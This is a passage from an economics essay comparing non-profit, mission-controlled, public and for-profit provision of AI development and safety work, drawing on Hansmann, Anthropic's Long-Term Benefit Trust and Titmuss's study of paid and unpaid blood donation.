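Hansmann found signs of this problem in American health care. In 1975 non-profits had a smaller share of private nursing homes in states where the elderly population had grown quickly. When hospitals expanded in the 1960s, for-profit hospitals gained the most ground on non-profits in the states whose populations grew fastest. He thought access to capital was the most natural explanation, though managers of non-profits may also have been less eager to grow. His concession applies even to services that non-profits would otherwise provide better than companies.

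Non-profits are also slow to shrink. Hansmann (1996), in *The Changing Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise*, imagined two hospitals, each with $100 million in assets. The investor-owned one earns 7.5% after tax, and the non-profit earns 3%. Investors earning only 3% would want the hospital to sell its buildings so they could put the money to better use. The non-profit has no investors to demand this, so it can reinvest its 3% every year and slowly take patients from its more efficient competitor. An AI laboratory with a large endowment and poor research could survive the same way.

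People who want more for-profit AI safety companies apply the capital argument to small organisations too. Much of the field depends on a few donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund's grants to AI safety projects ended. A company that loses one investor can look for another, even one who doesn't share its views about AI. If the company succeeds, its founders can put their gains into more safety work.

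Whether slow growth is a fault depends on the industry. When nursing homes expand too slowly, old people have to wait for a bed. But many critics of frontier AI developers want development to slow down, so they may regard a shortage of capital as partly an advantage, as long as less careful developers don't do the work instead.

Hansmann thought that non-profits short of capital could be worth subsidising, rather than replacing with companies, where they serve customers better. He used this to justify their exemption from corporate income tax. But the exemption helps only organisations with net income, so a developer that spends everything it receives on chips and staff would gain nothing from it and would need gifts or public money on a much larger scale. Shareholders could supply the money instead, but they would expect a return, which would give the developer a reason to skimp on quality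 that customers can't see. The non-profit form is supposed to weaken that incentive.

### Liability, customers and donors

Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, compares two ways for a government to treat AI developers. It could treat them as ordinary profit-seeking firms, make them pay for the harm they cause, and subsidise them openly if it wants more innovation. Or it could treat them as public-interest bodies and spare them expensive liability because they don't collect all the value they create. Nottingham argues for the first approach because it puts a figure on both the liability and the subsidy. Under the second, a developer can cite its mission to avoid liability, and the public then subsidises its risks without having decided to.

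A firm that wants only money should also respond predictably to a fine. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents lead to more spending on safety. A legislator can set the fine without knowing what the directors believe about AI. It would be harder to predict the behaviour of a non-profit board that chooses its own successors and thinks humanity's future depends on its laboratory coming first.

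Glaeser and Shleifer's model of softened incentives gives this argument limited support. The founder in the earlier example delivers a quality of 0.4 in a company and 0.8 in a non-profit. A fine of 0.2 for each unit of shortfall raises quality to 0.6 in the company and 1 in the non-profit. The increase is the same because the non-profit's founder cares half as much about losing money to a fine, but also half as much about spending it on quality. The company needs a fine of 0.6, three times as large, to reach full quality. On these assumptions, the company is no more responsive to fines than the non-profit, so any advantage would have to come from something else, such as courts being less willing to excuse a company.

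Liability also deters a company less when the damage it could cause exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will predictably spend no more than that to remove the risk, which is far too little. A non-profit has limited assets too, so its directors would need some reason other than money to do more.

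Compulsory insurance could help, since an insurer with enough money to pay for a disaster would charge careless developers more. But one commenter on Nottingham's essay objected that even the largest insurers are unwilling to enter this market. Nottingham doubts that developers behave like profit-maximising firms. Nottingham estimates that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the research needed for superintelligence, and many of them won't simply join whichever company pays most.

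A central argument in 2026 for making more AI safety work for-profit was that customers, like courts, can discipline an organisation. A non-profit can spend years on research that only its donors and a few colleagues believe in, while a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents soon finds out whether anyone wants it. A bank that isn't worried about superintelligence may still buy the software because it wants fewer incidents. Once such products are on sale, governments can require firms to use them. Advocates point to cybersecurity, where expensive break-ins led to a large commercial industry.

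Opponents of for-profit provision answer that customers pay for their own safety and rarely for the public's. A bank will buy a filter that stops its chatbot from insulting account holders, but it has much less reason to pay for research that makes AI models less useful to terrorists in another country. A safety company that follows its revenue will therefore drift towards problems like the bank's, and its managers will think each step is sensible because sales are rising. Donors who fund AI safety usually want to protect the public, though they can also steer an organisation badly if they misjudge how to do so.

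Advocates of for-profit provision accept that some companies will drift away from safety. They reply that researchers also chase publications and grants, and that a company's failure is at least visible. Bankruptcy is visible, but a company that sells plenty of software and does nothing about the risk to the public will look like a success.

Non-profits can also get feedback from customers. Epoch AI is a non-profit that sells work to AI companies, so it can learn from what they buy.

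### What non-profit status tells a buyer

The case for non-profits also assumes that a manager who can't take home the surplus will deliver higher quality where buyers can't observe it. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, rejects this assumption because it rests on comparing what the two kinds of manager gain from cheating. The article argues that each manager instead compares cheating with honest work in her own organisation. On this argument, both kinds of manager cheat, because low quality costs less and takes less effort, which gives them more income, leisure or both.

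According to the article, neither non-profits nor for-profits can overcharge for long, because buyers can see prices even when they can't see quality. Buyers won't pay for high quality they don't expect to get, so the price falls until managers of both can afford to supply only the lowest quality.

This criticism exposes a gap in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, where the founder saves only money by cutting quality. The nondistribution constraint makes saved money less valuable to her, but it doesn't change the value of saved effort. Suppose half of what she saves by cutting quality is her own effort. The company still delivers quality of 0.4, but the non-profit now delivers about 0.53 instead of 0.8. If she saves only effort, both deliver 0.4.

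The article goes too far in treating the two forms as equally untrustworthy, because that is true only in that extreme case. Safety tests cost mainly salaries and computing time, and the head of a non-profit can't pocket any money saved on them. But she can fully enjoy the satisfaction of releasing a model before a rival. The constraint should therefore do more to prevent cuts made to save money than haste to be first.

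*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* also argues that bad providers can adopt the non-profit form at little cost. An inefficient provider presumably has few profits to give up. In the earlier example, buyers offered 7.60 to a non-profit and 2.80 to a company. A founder willing to cheat could set up a non-profit, collect the 7.60, deliver nothing and spend the money on perks worth 3.80 to her. That is more than she would get from a company, and more than the 3.56 that the conscientious founder gets from her non-profit. If half of all non-profits had founders like this, their average quality would fall to 0.4, and buyers who knew this would offer non-profits only 2.80.

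Repeat customers may be able to deter founders from skimping on quality. *Nonprofit Status and Relational Sanctions* describes buyers who respond to bad results by not buying for a while. If this threat is strong enough, companies and non-profits deliver the same expected quality. But a non-profit's founder has less temptation to skimp, so a shorter punishment is enough to deter her. This can make non-profit status attractive even to a founder who cares only about her own return, especially when spending on quality has an uncertain effect on results. The effect seems uncertain in AI safety, since a careful developer can still have an accident and a careless one can avoid one by luck. However, customers can punish only the bad results they eventually notice.

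Companies can reassure buyers without becoming non-profits. In the model in *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar, 2026), for-profit founders can commit to high quality by keeping their philanthropy small. Certification can then sustain quality that buyers can't observe and make it easier for companies to grow.

If non-profit status reassured buyers, non-profits would probably advertise it. In *Does Nonprofit Status Signal Quality?*, Malani and David (2008) checked whether American hospitals, nursing homes and child care centres did so. They looked at the websites of 741 non-profit hospitals and 668 non-profit nursing homes, and at business listings in yellow pages telephone directories.

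Only about a quarter of the nursing homes and fewer than a fifth of the hospitals mentioned their status on their home page. More than a third of the organisations didn't mention it anywhere on their websites. In the yellow pages, 2 of 80 hospitals, 7 of 97 nursing homes and 13 of 467 child care centres mentioned it.

These organisations mentioned other facts about themselves more often. About 70% of religious hospitals mentioned their religion on their home page, and 33 of the 43 accredited child care centres, including for-profit ones, listed their accreditation. Malani and David also interviewed three hospital marketing directors. All three thought patients liked non-profit status and that advertisements should mention it, but none knew whether their own hospital's advertisements did.

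Malani and David don't claim to have disproved the signalling theory. Doctors may know which hospitals are non-profit and tell their patients, and hospitals may advertise their status in places the study didn't cover. Some patients may take non-profit status as a sign of inefficiency. Teaching hospitals mentioned their academic status no more often than non-profits mentioned their non-profit status, so a hospital's not mentioning a fact doesn't prove that patients don't value it. But many buyers seem to overlook whether a provider is non-profit. In a 1993 survey that Malani and David cite, only 56% of parents with children at non-profit day care centres knew that the centre was non-profit, and 14% called this an important consideration in their choice.

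A later study, *Wolves in sheep's clothing* (Jones, Propper and Smith, 2017), examined what happened when American consumers received better information about nursing homes. The non-profit share fell, as some homes closed and others changed sector. This is what one would expect if buyers had been relying on non-profit status in place of information they lacked. According to the working-paper version, the lowest-quality non-profits were the most likely to leave, so some poor homes had apparently benefited from a reputation they didn't deserve.

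*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain organisations that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. By 1996 Hansmann had come to partly agree. He still thought that non-profit status protected people who paid for services to others. But he saw reason to believe that non-profits funded by sales, at least in services such as health care and education, offered no significantly higher quality than companies charging similar prices.

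A foundation that pays for safety tests can read the tester's accounts and ask who controls the tester before making a grant. The foundation doesn't need an advertisement to learn the tester's legal form, so Malani and David's evidence has little bearing on this kind of buyer. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot is more like the parents in the day care survey, and a non-profit developer could not count on her to notice its status or pay extra for it.

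## Mission-controlled companies and public provision

A frontier developer needs money for chips even if its customers won't pay extra for non-profit status. It could raise that money by selling shares, but let people with no stake in the profits choose most of its directors. Alternatively, taxpayers could fund the work. Supporters of both arrangements hope to combine a large company's budget with a charity's restraint.

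### Purpose in place of shareholders

Non-profit foundations have long controlled successful companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and the German car-parts maker Mahle. Yet economists would expect a non-profit's managers to slack off or spend the surplus on themselves, because it has no shareholders to elect the directors, inspect the accounts and tie managers' pay to the share price. Contract failure can't explain these companies' success, since drinkers can judge a beer and car makers can test a part.

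In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), the law professors Hwang and Lund propose a theory of purposeful enterprise, in which a shared purpose can do much of what shareholders do in a for-profit company. It gives managers a goal. The head of Civica, a non-profit that makes affordable generic drugs, knows that a steep price rise would be a failure even if it brought in money. A purpose also motivates employees who believe in it, and it gives staff and customers a standard to appeal to when managers depart from it. Hwang and Lund add that an organisation without shareholders is more stable, because no investor can push it in a new direction. They don't claim that non-profits are more efficient in general.

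When quality is hidden, complaints from staff probably matter most. A customer can't see that a developer cut a safety test short, but the engineer who ran the test can. She may keep quiet, though. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hwang and Lund warn that performance-based pay may weaken the motivation that comes from purpose. An engineer whose shares are worth millions would also lose money if her complaint delayed a launch. A mission-controlled company that pays its staff in shares could therefore lose part of the benefit the theory predicts.

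Hwang and Lund also think that a purpose works only if people believe in it, and that giving up profits makes it believable, so they oppose laws that would force a purpose on every company. Their argument counts against O'Neill and colleagues' proposal to convert all the core AI laboratories, because nobody could infer anything about Google's motives from a legal form it had to adopt. The nondistribution constraint would still limit what its managers could take home, though.

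### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has about 1,400 foundations that own businesses. According to figures that Hwang and Lund cite, these foundations account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity, over 70% of its stock market value and roughly half of its research and development. In a 2013 working paper, Hansmann and the economist Steen Thomsen observed that foundation-owned companies perform as well as investor-owned ones.

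Their 2021 article, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, compared more than a hundred of these Danish companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each foundation was from the company's management, for instance whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies that were more separate from their foundations tended to have better financial results. Their preferred explanation was that a foundation board close to the managers sees the company as they do, while a more distant board judges it by its results, as an owner would. The finding is a correlation, so better-run foundations may have chosen to keep more distance.

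This evidence shows that a company can prosper under a foundation, so mission control need not ruin a business, but it doesn't measure product safety. If distance from the company helps by making a foundation behave more like an investor, that distance could make an AI developer more profitable without making it more careful. Trustees who are too distant may also never learn that a test was cut short.

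The Danish foundations also have a financial reason to want their companies to do well. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, spends the dividends it receives from Carlsberg on scientific research. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar incentive because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI. The trust that helps control Anthropic receives no dividends, so the Danish record is a poorer guide to how it will behave.

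### How Anthropic divides control

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, shareholders alone elect the directors who weigh such a purpose against returns. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the company's main innovation as a special class of shares that lets trustees elect a growing number of directors.

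The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for investors that October, states that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

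The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds, because the trust can choose only three of the seven directors on its own. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects those three directly, and shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. A listed company would normally need independent directors on this committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, and it has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

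The trust does not manage the company either. If the trustees thought Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was releasing models too early, they could not dismiss him directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes may have less to gain personally from a higher share price.

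The trust should become more important as the founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the founders' special share without paying for it. Other shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Until then, the people who run Anthropic also hold most of the power to resist the trust.

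The structure has not prevented Anthropic from raising money. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, which is more than 90 times what OpenAI's founders pledged to their non-profit. Investors bought the shares despite a warning in the filing that the company might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its purpose. They may have accepted that risk or thought the company would rarely make such decisions.

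In principle, this design could reduce the problem of hidden quality in a way that the nondistribution constraint can't. A director can ask for test results that customers will never see, and a director elected by the trust doesn't need shareholders' votes to keep the seat. This helps only if the director knows what to ask. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were the head of a drug company and a former White House official. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

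### Who can enforce the purpose

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purpose against profit. They need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading began, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $40 billion. The listing made it far easier to qualify, because a charity worried about AI could now buy $2 million of shares and sue.

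A lawsuit against directors for deciding not to run more tests would probably fail. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A board that read a report on running six more weeks of tests and decided against them would almost certainly not be held liable.

The trustees face pressure mainly from shareholders. The trust agreement, as its designers described it in 2023, allowed the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders to enforce it. Because the trustees have to see that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, these shareholders could take them to court for neglecting profit, but a member of the public who thought them too lax on safety could not sue. Anthropic had not published the agreement by October 2026, so outsiders couldn't check exactly what the trustees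 had promised.

Trustees can be lax without anyone noticing much. One of the four directors elected by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the seat was still empty five months later. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, but during those months they lacked the board majority that the structure was meant to give them.

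The law professor Tallarita argues that a contract can forbid an AI company to sell its technology to a for-profit firm, but can't specify when to dismiss a chief executive or how to weigh safety against sales in an unforeseen case. The board has to make those decisions, so somebody has to oversee the board. Investors have the power and the incentive to make a board pursue profit, but Tallarita argues that nobody has both the power and the incentive to make it pursue safety, and that AI companies should give outsiders legal powers and strong incentives to enforce their missions.

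Defenders of mission control can reply that trustees without shares have little reason to be lax, and that staff will complain if they are. Hwang and Lund's theory supports this reply, but only when the company's purpose is clear and specific. Civica's employees can tell whether it sells cheap drugs, but an AI company's employees will disagree about whether releasing a model in March instead of May served the long-term benefit of humanity.

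The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter worry about guardians with too much power. Gioino (2026) describes their main example, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, independent directors kept the right to protect its social mission and chose their own successors. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. American states sold their Unilever shares in protest, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights, so the refusal led to the outcome the directors had wanted to prevent.

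Fried prefers Anthropic's design because, at least before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects trustees who know this to steer the company but back off when investors strongly object. This makes the arrangement safer for investors, but it also makes the trust weakest when caution is most expensive. If thezvi's reading is right, the power to overrule the trust now lies with founders and employees, who may care more about safety than the average investor but whose work the trust is supposed to check.

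### Public ownership

A government that owned an AI laboratory would have no shareholders to satisfy, and in principle would count harm to all its citizens, whether or not they were customers. In 2001, the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak concluded that when two partners in a project that benefits everyone can't write a complete contract, the partner who values the benefits most should own the project, even if the other's contribution matters more.

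Suppose a foundation and a government run a safety laboratory together, and everyone can use its results. The foundation values each unit of results at $3 million and the government at $1 million. Each can make an investment that adds 10 units, worth $40 million to them combined. If they stop cooperating, whichever of them owns the laboratory carries on alone, and the other's contribution is lost. While they cooperate, they split the gains from cooperating equally.

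| Owner | Foundation's return on its own investment | Government's return on its own investment |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $30 million | $20 million |
| Government | $20 million | $10 million |

If the foundation owns the laboratory, its 10 units survive a quarrel, so it can count on the full $30 million that they are worth to it. If the government owns the laboratory, the foundation's units would be lost in a quarrel. Because the government can threaten to let that happen, the foundation ends up with half of the $40 million, or $20 million, and would refuse to invest if the cost were $25 million.

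The government gets less from its investment when it is the owner, because the results would then still benefit the foundation if the two fell out, so the foundation has no reason to pay for them. Foundation ownership therefore gives both partners more reason to invest. If the government valued the results more than the foundation did, the numbers would be reversed and the government should be the owner.

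The case for public ownership depends on what the government wants. A government that cares about preventing accidents may value safety research more than any charity does. But if a government gives little weight to harm abroad, or cares more about staying ahead of a rival state than about safety, a foundation with a worldwide mission could be the better owner.

The economist Patrick Francois offered a different argument for public provision in 2000, based on workers who care about the service they provide. Such a worker might still put in less effort at a company if she expects the owner to fix any problems to protect his profits. A government manager has less reason to step in because he can't keep any profit. A worker in a public service therefore does the work, knowing that it may not get done otherwise. The same should be true in a non-profit, since its managers can't keep the profit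 either.

This argument is less convincing for hidden quality. An owner steps in only if he notices that something is missing and expects to lose money over it. If no customer will find out about a skipped test, a conscientious tester at a company can't rely on the owner to have someone else run it, so she has as much reason to run it herself as a government tester has.

Proposals for public AI development rely more on security and cost than on either of these theories. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies could build frontier models in a joint project with companies. They would start with a pilot, increase their investment if it went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce AI chips would be the main incentive to join. Belfield thinks such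 a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

Belfield expected frontier models to become too expensive for almost every company to train, and wrote that no start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that might be needed by 2030. Anthropic, which was three years old when Belfield wrote this, had raised $141 billion by June 2026, before its listing, according to thezvi. Private investors seem able to pay, so the case for public money now has to rest more on safety and security.

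The security argument is stronger. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could be expected to keep out criminal gangs. Governments have long experience of guarding dangerous technology. But a laboratory that guards its models as military secrets would probably guard its test results too, and outside testers such as METR might never see them. Almost no one could then assess the aspects of quality that customers already cannot see.

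Political control brings its own pressures. A minister who wants good news before an election has as much reason to hurry a launch as a chief executive before a conference. Public officials also have their own views of an organisation's purpose. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey was offered $12.5 billion for its stake. The sale would have helped to secure the future of the school the trust supports. Hwang and Lund describe how Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it because it could devastate the town where the company employed about 6,200 people. The trust gave up the sale. Officials can enforce a purpose, as Tallarita wants somebody to do, but they will tend to enforce the purpose that matters to their voters.

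States can also race one another. In November 2024 an advisory commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence before anyone else. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project would alarm China and invite sabotage. Belfield's plan could end the race among companies inside the alliance. It would do less about the race with China, because it leaves agreements with adversaries until last, after the alliance has spent years building frontier models without them.

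A partnership with companies also brings back the problem that Hart and colleagues found in private prisons, where contractors can cut costs in harmful ways without breaching their contracts.

### What would beat a non-profit

A mission-controlled company can raise far more money than an ordinary non-profit, but the money makes the world safer only if the company is more careful than the developers it overtakes. The most convincing evidence that a trust can keep a company careful would be a case in which directors chosen by the trust held back a profitable model against the founders' wishes, for a reason no customer could see, and kept their seats afterwards. A voluntary delay by cautious founders would be weak evidence of the trust's influence, because it could be explained by the founders' own caution.

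A public laboratory would have to delay a model even when a rival state was about to release one, publish bad test results about its own work, and stay just as careful under the next government. A joint project would need contracts that don't reward its private partners for finishing early.

Organisations that only test models need little capital, so a mission-controlled company has few advantages over a non-profit to offset the drawbacks of having shareholders. A state tester could have one large advantage, because a government can pass a law requiring developers to hand over their models, while a non-profit such as METR has to ask developers for access.

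## What paying for blood did to its safety and supply

In the 1960s no laboratory could tell whether a pint of blood carried hepatitis, a viral infection of the liver. A patient might not fall ill until six months after a transfusion, and by then doctors could seldom prove that the blood was the cause. Richard Titmuss compared Britain and the United States, which obtained blood in very different ways, to study how payment affects a product whose safety nobody can check.

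### Titmuss's comparison

In Britain a public service collected all the blood from unpaid donors, and neither hospitals nor patients paid for what they used. The United States had thousands of separate blood banks, run by the Red Cross, hospitals, local non-profits and companies. In *The Gift of Blood* (1971), an essay from his book *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Titmuss estimated that American donors sold about a third of the six million units that the banks collected each year. Roughly half came from people replacing blood that they or a relative had used, or earning credit in case they needed some later. Only 9% came from volunteers who gave freely to strangers. Drug companies also bought most of another two million units of plasma, the liquid part of blood, to make medicines. Titmuss admitted that some of these figures were guesswork.

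Titmuss also compared the two systems on waste, cost and ethics. Britain wasted only 1–2% of its blood and the United States at least 10%, according to *Blood and Thunder*, the economist Robert Solow's review of Titmuss's book. The New York Review of Books put American waste at about 30%, probably because it didn't allow for old blood that the banks turned into plasma. Titmuss found that a unit cost five to fifteen times as much in the United States. Above all, he objected that the poor were supplying blood to the rich, and that a market in blood "represses the expression of altruism".

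Titmuss thought that paying for blood would discourage gifts, and that a country relying on paid donors would get worse blood and waste more of it. As Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation*, he did not predict that payment would leave hospitals with less blood, though people often remember him as doing so. On Solow's figures, the two countries Titmuss compared each collected about three donations a year per hundred inhabitants. An experiment that only counts donors therefore tests a small part of his argument.

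His comparison also doesn't separate paying donors from running a blood bank for profit. American community blood banks were generally non-profits, but some of them got more than half of their blood from paid donors.

### Why a paid donor might hide an illness

Without a test, a blood bank had to rely mainly on what donors said about their health. Someone who had come for $5 would go home without it if they admitted to having had hepatitis, whereas a volunteer had no money to lose. The fee also attracted people who badly needed money, and in American cities some of them were drug users who shared needles. Payment could therefore make blood more dangerous both by changing who came and by giving them a reason to lie. Both effects could occur even if payment never made anyone less generous, and a non-profit that paid its donors would face them too.

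Studies of American patients also linked paid blood to hepatitis. In one Chicago study, 40% of the blood came from paid donors, and 3.6% of transfused patients later developed hepatitis. National projections from that and similar studies suggested about 75,000 cases a year. In nine Boston teaching hospitals that bought no commercial blood, researchers found only 171 cases in 12 years, which suggested a national figure of about 3,500. The Boston count included only patients ill enough to return to hospital, so the true gap was probably smaller.

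Paul Schmidt and his colleagues made a better comparison at the National Institutes of Health hospital near Washington. They followed 68 heart-surgery patients in two groups that were similar in age, illness and type of operation. In the group that received 94% of its blood from commercial banks, 53% of patients developed hepatitis. In the group that received 97% of its blood from volunteers, none did. Patients in both groups received nearly 20 units on average. If every commercial unit was equally risky, the 53% rate implies a risk of about 4% per unit, which was a serious danger even for a patient who needed only one.

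The commercial blood came from the Mississippi Valley and an East Coast port, while the volunteers lived around Washington, so region may explain part of the difference. The hospital stopped using paid donors around 1970 and began screening for one type of hepatitis at about the same time. The share of its heart patients who developed hepatitis then fell from about a third to about a tenth. No one can say exactly how much each change contributed, but the remaining cases show that volunteers' blood could be dangerous too.

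### The economists' replies

Solow accepted that paid donors raised the risk of hepatitis, but he thought Titmuss had a weak case that selling blood discourages giving. He had often missed his local blood drive, but never because a market for blood existed. When the sociologist Nathan Glazer asked some Harvard students about it, none mentioned the market either. Solow suspected that the United States had begun buying blood because it already had too few volunteers.

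He also doubted that comparing two countries could show much about causes. Britain had a national health service and a strong memory of the war. In nearly 12% of their answers about why they first gave blood, British donors mentioned the war effort or time in the armed forces. Less than 2% of Seattle's blood went out of date, although the city seems to have had commercial blood banks.

Kenneth Arrow, who had earlier explained why patients distrust profit in medicine, replied to Titmuss in 1972. He argued that a market gives people an extra choice, since anyone who wants to give blood for free still can. He also thought that societies should not waste their limited supply of altruism where prices would work.

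*Altruism and Commerce* (Singer, 1973) defended Titmuss against Arrow. Singer thought altruism was like an ability that grows with use and fades without it. Psychologists had found that people were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just seen someone help another driver in trouble. Singer also thought that a market changes what a gift of blood means. One British donor had told Titmuss that sick people can't get blood from supermarkets, so others have to come forward. That reason is weaker once hospitals can buy blood.

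Singer supported this with national trends. Between 1961 and 1967, donations rose by 31% in England and Wales, while collections fell at American banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors. Japan began paying donors in 1951 to supply American forces in Korea, and later bought 98% of its blood. But a country that is short of volunteers also tends to buy more blood, so the American figures fit Solow's explanation as well as Singer's. Japan is a better case for Singer because payment there began with a war, though nobody knows how many Japanese would have volunteered without pay as hospitals needed more blood.

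The economist Reuben Kessel blamed the law for unsafe blood. Havighurst (2009), in *Trafficking in Human Blood*, explains that a New York court ruled in 1954 that a transfusion was a service, not a sale. Patients who caught hepatitis therefore had to prove negligence, whereas the maker of a faulty product was usually liable even without negligence. Most states did the same. In 1974 Kessel argued that suppliers should bear the risk of bad blood because they could do more than patients to reduce it.

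In an example with invented prices, a hospital can buy a pint of blood from a paid donor for $25, with a 4% risk of hepatitis, or from a volunteer for $40, with a 0.4% risk. Each infection causes $2,000 of harm.

| | Paid donor's pint | Volunteer's pint |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $25 | $40 |
| Expected harm to the patient | $80 | $8 |
| Cost to a hospital with no liability | $25 | $40 |
| Cost if it pays for all the harm | $105 | $48 |
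| Cost if patients can trace one infection in ten | $33 | $40.80 |

A hospital with no liability buys the paid donor's blood to save $15. If it has to pay for all the harm, it buys the volunteer's blood. But if patients can trace only one infection in ten to a transfusion, the paid donor's blood is cheaper again. This is a serious problem for Kessel's argument, because Titmuss had stressed that people could rarely establish where an infection came from. Havighurst's answer is an insurance scheme that would automatically pay patients for transfusion-related infections without a trial, though someone would still have to recognise the infection and its probable cause.

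A little evidence suggests that liability changed behaviour. In 1970 the highest court in Illinois made hospitals liable for contaminated blood even without proof of negligence. A doctor who ran a hospital blood bank there reported that the ruling had affected the use of blood far more than the hospital's educational efforts had. The state legislature soon restored the exemption. But liability can't explain the whole gap between the two countries, because British patients also had to prove negligence and the blood they received was still much safer.

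### Labels, tests and heat

The American government largely sided with Titmuss. In 1973 it announced a policy of collecting whole blood only from volunteers, because commercial blood caused a disproportionate amount of hepatitis. From 1978 federal rules required every unit of blood for transfusion to be labeled as coming from a paid or a volunteer donor. The rules counted donors as paid only if their reward was cash or easy to turn into cash. They did not ban payment, but hospitals largely stopped using paid donors' blood. Healy writes in *Last Best Gifts* that many people still believe Americans mainly sell their blood, although this stopped being true decades ago.

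Hospitals could learn from the label where the blood came from, but not whether it was infected. Even this limited information changed what they bought. Labels did not lead to safe blood for the rich and cheap, risky blood for the poor on any large scale, though Solow had worried they would. This was probably because doctors and hospitals chose the blood, and few would have wanted to explain to a patient why they had picked the riskier kind.

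Laboratory tests reduced the need to trust donors. Blood banks began testing for hepatitis B in the early 1970s, for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 1985, and for hepatitis C in 1990. Until each test arrived, using volunteers offered only partial protection. Regulation's *AIDS and the Blood Bankers* (1986) estimated that about 10% of Americans who received transfusions still got hepatitis, more than a decade after the government turned to volunteers. (This can't be compared directly with the 3.6% in Chicago, since doctors had become better at finding mild cases.)

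Tests can also miss a recent infection. In 1986 two people developed AIDS from blood that had passed the HIV test, because the donor had given it before producing the antibodies that the test detected. Newer tests detect the virus's genetic material, which reveals an infection much earlier. In rich countries, the risk of catching HIV from a unit of blood is now below one in a million.

Plasma was harder to keep safe because manufacturers mix plasma from many people. If one donor in a thousand carries a virus, the chance that a pool contains it is 1% with 10 donors, 39% with 500 and more than 99% with 5,000. For this reason, Britain had limited some pools to fewer than ten donors as early as 1945. But medicines for haemophilia, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly, came from pools of thousands, so even choosing donors very carefully could not make them safe.

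Manufacturers solved most of this problem in the 1980s by learning to destroy viruses in the plasma, either with heat or with solvents and detergents that break up a virus's fatty outer coat. A regulator can inspect this process without knowing whether donors told the truth. These methods work well against HIV and hepatitis B and C, though viruses without a fatty coat can survive the solvents and detergents.

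Paid donors still seem to carry more infections than unpaid donors. Niza and colleagues cite two reviews of observational studies that found more viruses in paid donors' blood, and a Lithuanian study that found poorer-quality blood in first-time paid donors. These findings are about donors and the blood they give. The risk to patients is much lower once manufacturers have tested and treated the plasma. American plasma companies also hold back a new donor's plasma until the donor returns and passes the tests a second time.

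Governments have therefore ended up with different rules for blood and plasma. The World Health Organization still wants all donations to be unpaid. The United States lets companies pay for plasma and people give it twice a week, and American donors supply most of the plasma used to make medicine worldwide. Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic also allow some payment or compensation. A European Union law that takes full effect in August 2027 keeps unpaid donation as the principle but lets countries compensate donors. Many countries that refuse to pay their own donors import medicines made from plasma that Americans were paid to give.

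### When public and charitable services failed

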